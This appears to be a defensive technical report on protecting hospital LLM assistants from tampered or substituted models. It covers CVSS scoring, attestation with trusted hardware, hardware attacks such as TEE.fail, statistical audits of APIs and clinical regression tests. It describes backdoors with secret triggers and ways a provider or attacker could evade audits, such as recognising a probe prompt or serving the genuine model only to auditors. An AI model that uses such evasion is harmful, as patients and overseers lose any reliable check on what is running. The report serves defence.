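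Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that an attacker who intervenes in medical procedures does high damage to the system's integrity (0.56) and none to its confidentiality or availability, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 and rounding up to one decimal place gives a base score of 7.5, which CVSS classes as high.

A path through the tree has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which is the attack itself. An OR node has the exploitability of its easiest step, since the attacker can choose, while an AND node has that of its hardest. The execution step gets low complexity if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and high complexity otherwise, including when there is a tie. The exploitability of the whole path is the lower of the values for the preconditions and the execution step.

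### The two flaws behind the tampering score

The tampering path requires that the attacker gain access to the model's files and that the hospital lack a check that would reveal a changed file. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent each precondition with one real flaw.

In this scenario, the attacker gains access through a flaw in MLflow, the open-source model registry. According to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2023-6018* (2023), a record in a vulnerability database, an attacker could overwrite any file on a server hosting MLflow without logging in. A hospital might keep its models on such a server, so the flaw fits the threat well. Exploiting it also requires no user interaction, so its exploitability score is 3.89.

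Linkr, a small program for downloading files, lacked an integrity check. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-59334* (2025) explains that Linkr didn't verify its manifests, which list the files to download, so an attacker could add a malicious file and the program would download it. Version 2.0.1 fixed this by comparing the manifest's checksum with that of the original. A similar missing check would let a fake model update through, although Linkr itself has nothing to do with language models.

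The attack on Linkr works only if a user runs a command to extract the files, so its value for user interaction is 0.62 and its exploitability is 2.84. If no user action were required, its exploitability would be 3.89. A hospital process that installs updates automatically would not need a user to act, so 2.84 may be too low in that setting.

This difference shows that Nagaraja and Bahsi scored the path as if either precondition were enough. If the attacker needed both, the path would score no more than 2.84, not the published 3.89, and the base score would be 6.5. Yet they write that the two vulnerabilities "together" allow an attacker to replace a model undetected, which suggests that both are necessary. That reading also makes more sense for a fake update, because an attacker who can overwrite a model's files gains little if the hospital checks them properly before loading, and a missing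 check is harmless if nobody can change the files or deliver others.

### What signing does to the score

Nagaraja and Bahsi calculate how much signing would lower the score for the orchestrator, but they don't do this for the tampering score. If a hospital signs and verifies the orchestrator's files, they change the rating for attack complexity from low to high and for privileges required from none to low, because the attacker would first have to compromise a signing key.

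This report's own calculation, below, applies the same two changes to the missing integrity check in the tampering path. The exploitability of Linkr's flaw falls from 2.84 to 1.18 (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62). One precondition now has low complexity and the other high, so the tie rule gives the execution step high complexity, which lowers its exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22. The last column adds a restriction on who can write to the model store, scored with the values Nagaraja and Bahsi use for restricting writes to the orchestrator's shared memory.

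| Assumption | No defence | Signing | Signing and restricted write access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either precondition is enough | 3.89 (base 7.5) | 2.22 (base 5.9) | 1.62 (base 5.3) |
| The attacker needs both | 2.84 (base 6.5) | 1.18 (base 4.8) | 1.18 (base 4.8) |
| The attacker needs both, and updates install automatically | 3.89 (base 7.5) | 1.62 (base 5.3) | 1.62 (base 5.3) |

Signing lowers the threat from high to medium in the first and third rows. In the second row, the threat is already medium, and signing lowers the score by 1.7 points.

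The improvement in the first row depends entirely on the tie rule. Access to the files still scores 3.89 after signing, so only the change to the execution step lowers the path's score. Treating a tie as high complexity makes the attack look harder, so it is the less cautious choice, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative. If a tie counted as low complexity, signing would leave the score at 7.5. The other two rows don't depend on the tie rule, because the signature check itself limits the path.

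When the attacker needs both, restricting write access adds nothing to the score. It would still be a sensible precaution in case someone steals the publisher's signing key. The calculation also assumes that the hospital checks who signed the model and whether the release is current, because signing alone doesn't stop a rollback.

### Why most threats score 7.5

Nagaraja and Bahsi score 15 branches across three attack trees, which cover interference with medical procedures, leaks of patient records and loss of access to them. Thirteen branches score 7.5. The other two are interception of a web session, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, at 6.5. In the tree for interference with medical procedures, prompt injection, session mismanagement, orchestration errors and model tampering all score 7.5, although the earlier assessment rated prompt injection more likely than tampering.

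They reply that they deliberately picked threats that an attacker can easily carry out over a network, and assumed for each goal high damage of one kind and none of the others. This leaves few possible values, so different attacks easily end up with the same score. They say that equal scores do not mean equal risks, and that the useful results are the structure of the trees and the change in score when a hospital adds a defence. They also expect CVSS 4.0, which distinguishes attack conditions more finely, to separate the threats better.

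This is a fair defence of using the method to compare countermeasures. In the prompt injection path, for example, protecting users' computers lowers the score only to 6.5, because the attacker can use another way in, while hardening all five ways in lowers it to 5.3. But they also describe the scores as a tool for ranking, and a hospital can't use them to rank threats with the same score. Someone deciding whether to spend first on prompt injection or on model updates would learn more from the likelihoods in the first assessment, even though these are rougher.

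The scores are also identical because the scoring treats each borrowed flaw as if the hospital had it. CVSS rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw that exists, whether one hospital in ten has it or one in a thousand. A hospital that runs a patched MLflow server does not have the flaw behind the tampering score. The worst case is a reasonable starting point for an early design with no defences, but 7.5 is not the probability that someone will attack.

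If a person has to approve high-impact actions, Nagaraja and Bahsi change user interaction in the formula from "none" to "required", which lowers a step's exploitability by 27% whether or not the reviewer notices anything wrong. They rate the cost of this measure 4 out of 4, the highest level, because of the staff it needs. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were in effect such reviewers, and when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer about two times in three. A reviewer who checks the dose in a separate reference would probably do better than one who reads only the assistant's explanation.

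Monitoring doesn't lower the exploitability score, because alerts and logs don't make a single successful attack harder to carry out. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat monitoring as a separate way to limit the damage. For a fake update, the damage depends heavily on how long the model stays in use. In the invented hospital above, staff would make about 38 wrong decisions if the fake took a month to discover, but only about four if it took three days.

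## Checking which model is actually running

A hospital that confirms a model is genuine and current at download may still be running a different one a week later. Someone with access to the model store can replace the files, a server can load the wrong folder when it restarts, and an intruder on the server can alter the weights in memory without changing the files on disk.

### Checks at download, at load and during service

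| When the hospital checks | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At download | A fake or damaged file from outside | Any later change |
| At load | Files that someone changed in storage | Changes in memory after loading |
| During service | Changes to the running model | Changes to parts it hasn't checked yet |

If software checks a model at load by reading the files once to hash them and again to load them, an attacker who controls the disk can swap the files between the two reads. PAL\*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying data into protected memory before hashing it, so the digest is computed from the same copy that the computer uses. Sentry also avoids it, by hashing weights in GPU memory.

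Repeatedly hashing a whole model while it runs would slow it down. *AttestLLM* (2025), a system for models on users' own devices, instead checks a few randomly chosen layers at intervals, so an attacker can't predict which ones. If an attacker has altered one of a model's 32 layers and each check covers two, a single check has a 6.25% chance of including the altered layer. It takes 47 checks to reach a 95% chance, and the altered model could answer many questions in the meantime.

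An intruder with full control of the server could also replace the checking program with one that always reports a match. To rule this out, the hospital needs evidence that can't be forged by the server's own software.

### Remote attestation with trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a running program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. Server processors from Intel and AMD can run a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer) in a TEE, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can be part of the same TEE. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report on what is running in the TEE, and a remote client checks the report.

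1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digest of its initial contents, called a measurement.
2. The model server inside the virtual machine loads the weights, hashes them and adds their digest to the report.
3. The processor's attestation system signs the report with a key tied to the hardware. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
4. The client checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the digests with the ones it expects.

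The client could be the orchestrator, which would refuse to send questions until the check succeeds. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains why the client needs to check both the server and the weights. The launch measurement covers the server software, and the client can trust the weights' digest only because it has verified the program that computed the digest. If the server is open source, a hospital can work out the expected measurement by building the software itself. It can take the expected digests of the weights from the publisher's signed manifest, provided the server hashes the files the same way the publisher does.

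The client also has to reject old reports and reports from other machines. It can detect old reports by sending a random number that must appear in the signed report. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) describes a server that also creates an encryption key inside the TEE, so the client can tell that it is connected to the machine in the report.

A digest only identifies a model. If a hospital has approved a fake and recorded its digest, remote attestation will keep confirming that the fake is running. Imamura proposes testing the model inside a TEE and signing the score together with the weights' digest. So far the prototype only scans Python code for security faults, and a developer could run many tests and publish only the best results.

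The overhead depends on how often the server hashes the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model. Hashing the weights for a single question increased the run time from 15 seconds to 43. Hashing them once in a session of 50 questions increased the total time from 227 seconds to 256. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result. The TEE itself adds little overhead on a busy server. Cai and colleagues measured a 2.9% loss of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests.

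### Attacks on the hardware

Remote attestation fails if an attacker gets the signing key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 attack of the same name in which researchers did this. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover a key that Intel's attestation depends on. They could then sign a report for any software. They also used a report from another computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a workload outside any TEE.

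Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible because Intel can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Earlier in 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), researchers had published two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, on servers with an older type of memory.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a compromised operating system kernel. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network from abroad can't attach a device to the server's memory, but a technician with a key to the server room could. A hospital that rents servers depends on the cloud company's physical security. One defence is to accept reports only from particular processors in known, secure locations.

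Other weaknesses are in the chips' own software and design. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a flaw in February 2025 in how AMD checks signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could load malicious microcode on machines with AMD's TEE. Chip makers can revoke trust in affected versions, so the client should check for revocations too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, and the links matter when a model needs several GPUs. The next generation encrypts both.

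### Comparing an API's answers with a reference model

A hospital that uses an API usually gets neither the model files nor a hardware report. The answers could come from a fake endpoint or from a provider that has accepted a fake update. Most research concerns a third possibility, a provider that quietly substitutes a cheaper model to save money. The tests developed in this research are still useful to hospitals because they compare the answers with those of the advertised model.

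One method, model equality testing, collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy. Let k(x, y) be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If x and x′ are answers from the API and y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, the test computes

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average. If both sources run the same model, their answers resemble each other as much as they resemble answers from the same source, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the two sets of answers and recalculates it.

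Cai and colleagues' 2025 audit compared this test with several others. The first row's figures for different models and sizes come from earlier research.

| Test | What it detected | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on each model's style | Different models (about 98% accuracy) and sizes (about 80%) | Quantised copies (about 50%, no better than guessing) |
| Asking the model what it is | Some different model families | Quantised copies, other sizes and false identities planted in hidden instructions |
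| Model equality testing | Some large models replaced entirely by quantised copies | Small quantised models, and mixtures in which 20% of answers came from the substitute |
| Benchmark scores | Clearly weaker models | Quantised copies, and providers that recognise the benchmark questions |

Benchmark scores don't reliably show which model is running. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because even with random word choice switched off, answers from API services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model in 100 queries.

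Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest software-based evidence. These measure how likely each possible next token was under the model, and they can differ even when the output text is the same. But they vary slightly between genuine copies of a model on different hardware, and many providers don't reveal them.

### Detecting partial substitution and later changes

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, get more out of the text alone. They run the advertised model locally and calculate how surprising it finds each token of the API's answer. If sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ the surprise expected there and σₜ² its variance, an answer's score is

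z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all their answers. The method therefore fits a temperature to the whole batch before counting the answers that still score above 3. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints running the advertised model. In simulated audits of 200 requests where a substitute model gave 10% of the answers, the test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

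The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which is what an attacker would serve in a rollback. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the test caught this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. A model with one planted falsehood would probably be even harder to detect. The alarm threshold ranged from five to eight unusual answers out of 200, and a falsehood that affects one question in 500 would change an average of 0.4 answers out of 200.

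A hospital can also compare an API's current behaviour with its past behaviour, which doesn't require a copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the client regularly sends the single letter "x" and compares the log probabilities of the first token in the reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.915 at detecting small changes to five open models. A fixed set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and model equality testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year for the single-letter method, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for model equality testing.

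Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 189 real endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they could not share details. A hospital therefore can't tell from an alarm alone whether the cause is an attack or a routine software update. Differences from the reference model are also common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama endpoints tested deviated from the reference weights.

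A lack of alarms doesn't show that the model is genuine either. If the fake was already running when the hospital recorded its baseline, there will be no change to detect. The operator of a fake endpoint could also recognise the letter "x" and forward it to the real model.

### Committed internal features

A dishonest provider can defeat many audits by running the advertised model for the auditor and a substitute for everyone else. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a method that makes the provider commit to evidence about each answer before it knows what the auditor will check. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once.

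1. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at one agreed layer.
2. It combines these records in a Merkle tree, the structure Sentry uses for weights, and sends the final digest with the answer.
3. The auditor picks random positions in the answer, and the provider has to reveal the features recorded there. They must fit the digest it has already sent.
4. The auditor compares the features with reference values from the genuine model and rejects the session if they differ too much on average.

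Liu tested 17 substitutes, including small models fine-tuned to imitate the genuine model's features, and the method rejected all of them. The best imitation scored 4.19, above the rejection threshold of 1.509. In a direct comparison, an older method, which requests evidence only after the model has answered, missed all 11 substitutes. Recording the features added 18.5% to the computing time for single requests, but at most 2.1% when the server handled 32 at once.

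Liu set the alarm threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could raise a false alarm. Zero false alarms in 112 runs would normally be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%, but a fair estimate would need new runs. The models had only 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

The method also relies partly on the provider wanting to save money. A provider can answer with a substitute and take the features from the genuine model, but running both removes most of the saving. The extra cost wouldn't deter someone who wants to give patients harmful advice. Liu suggests combining the method with a TEE, which could show that the features and the answer came from the same model.

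Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the provider or the hardware. They let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights, but they are still slow. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that proving an answer with the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process the prompt. A provider that keeps its weights secret can also commit to a model made largely of zeros that does the work of a much smaller one, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) demonstrates.

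### Clinical test questions before and after an update

A hospital also needs to know whether a new version gives safe answers, even if the version's origin is certain. It can test the current version and each proposed update on a fixed set of clinical questions. A targeted edit may not show up in a benchmark score, so the set should cover the errors that would do the most harm at that hospital.

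Pharmacists and doctors could write questions about maximum doses, dangerous drug combinations, allergies and emergencies, with an acceptable answer for each and a list of errors that would endanger a patient. The set should include tasks, such as drafting a medication plan, as well as factual questions. Both versions should run with the hospital's own quantisation, chat template and settings.

Staff should compare the results question by question, because two versions with the same score can make different errors. If both answer 470 of 500 questions correctly, the new version may still have corrected 15 old errors and made 15 new ones. If one of the new errors is a fatal dose, the hospital should hold the update until a clinician has reviewed it. Staff should compare the drug, dose or diagnosis in each answer rather than the wording, which can change for harmless reasons. Repeating each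 question a few times would help separate real changes from random variation.

Some of the questions should stay secret and change from time to time, because an attacker who knew them all could train a fake model to answer them correctly.

### How many questions are enough

A fixed set can miss faults that nobody thought to ask about, so a hospital might add random questions from real use. If a fault appears in a fraction p of such questions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n questions is

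P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one in 1,000 questions, a test of 500 questions has only a 39% chance of revealing it. To raise that chance to 95%, the hospital needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 questions. If a test of 3,000 questions reveals no fault, the hospital can be 95% confident that faults affect no more than about one question in 1,000. At 2,000 questions a day, that could still mean two faulty answers daily.

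Someone also has to recognise the wrong answer. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the hospital needs about 6,000 questions. Reading even 3,000 answers at two minutes each would take 100 hours, which is a lot for a monthly update. Targeted questions take much less work. If a tampered model gives a false dose 90% of the time when asked about a particular drug, one question about that drug has a 90% chance of exposing it.

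None of this works well against a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the trigger is a random string of eight letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and tests may never include the right one. The hospital's main protection is to establish where the model came from.

### After a mismatch

If the running model's digest doesn't match the approved one, the hospital should stop using the model and keep a copy for investigation. An unexplained statistical difference is weaker evidence, but it justifies rerunning the clinical questions immediately.

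To restore the service, the hospital needs an earlier version whose digest it has already verified, stored where the update process can't overwrite it. Its rollback protection must allow this one version. If an intruder may control the server, staff should install the model on a clean machine. If the hospital uses the model through an API, it can't restore the model itself, so it needs a second provider or a way to work without the assistant.

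The hospital then has to find out which answers came from the fake. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can tie each answer to its model by signing the digests of the question, the answer, the weights and the tokenizer together. The hospital should also record the chat template and any adapter. Digests don't show what anyone asked, so the hospital also has to keep the full prompt, the answer, the time and the patient's identity. This log should be on a separate system that an intruder on the model server can't change. It should have the same privacy protection as other patient records.

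In the earlier example of a hospital with 2,000 questions a day, a fake model that ran for 30 days would have given 60,000 answers. If staff know which drug is affected, they could search the log and find about 120 answers about it, of which about 108 would be false. They could then check those patients' records for a wrong prescription.

If nobody knows what the attacker changed, the hospital can rerun all 60,000 logged prompts on a genuine copy and have software flag answers that differ in a drug, dose or diagnosis. Many differences will be harmless, so clinicians would have to start with the most dangerous ones. This search can find a backdoor that testing missed, because any trigger that affected a patient must be in the logged prompts. Patients who used the assistant directly may be the hardest to help, since their medical records may not mention the advice.
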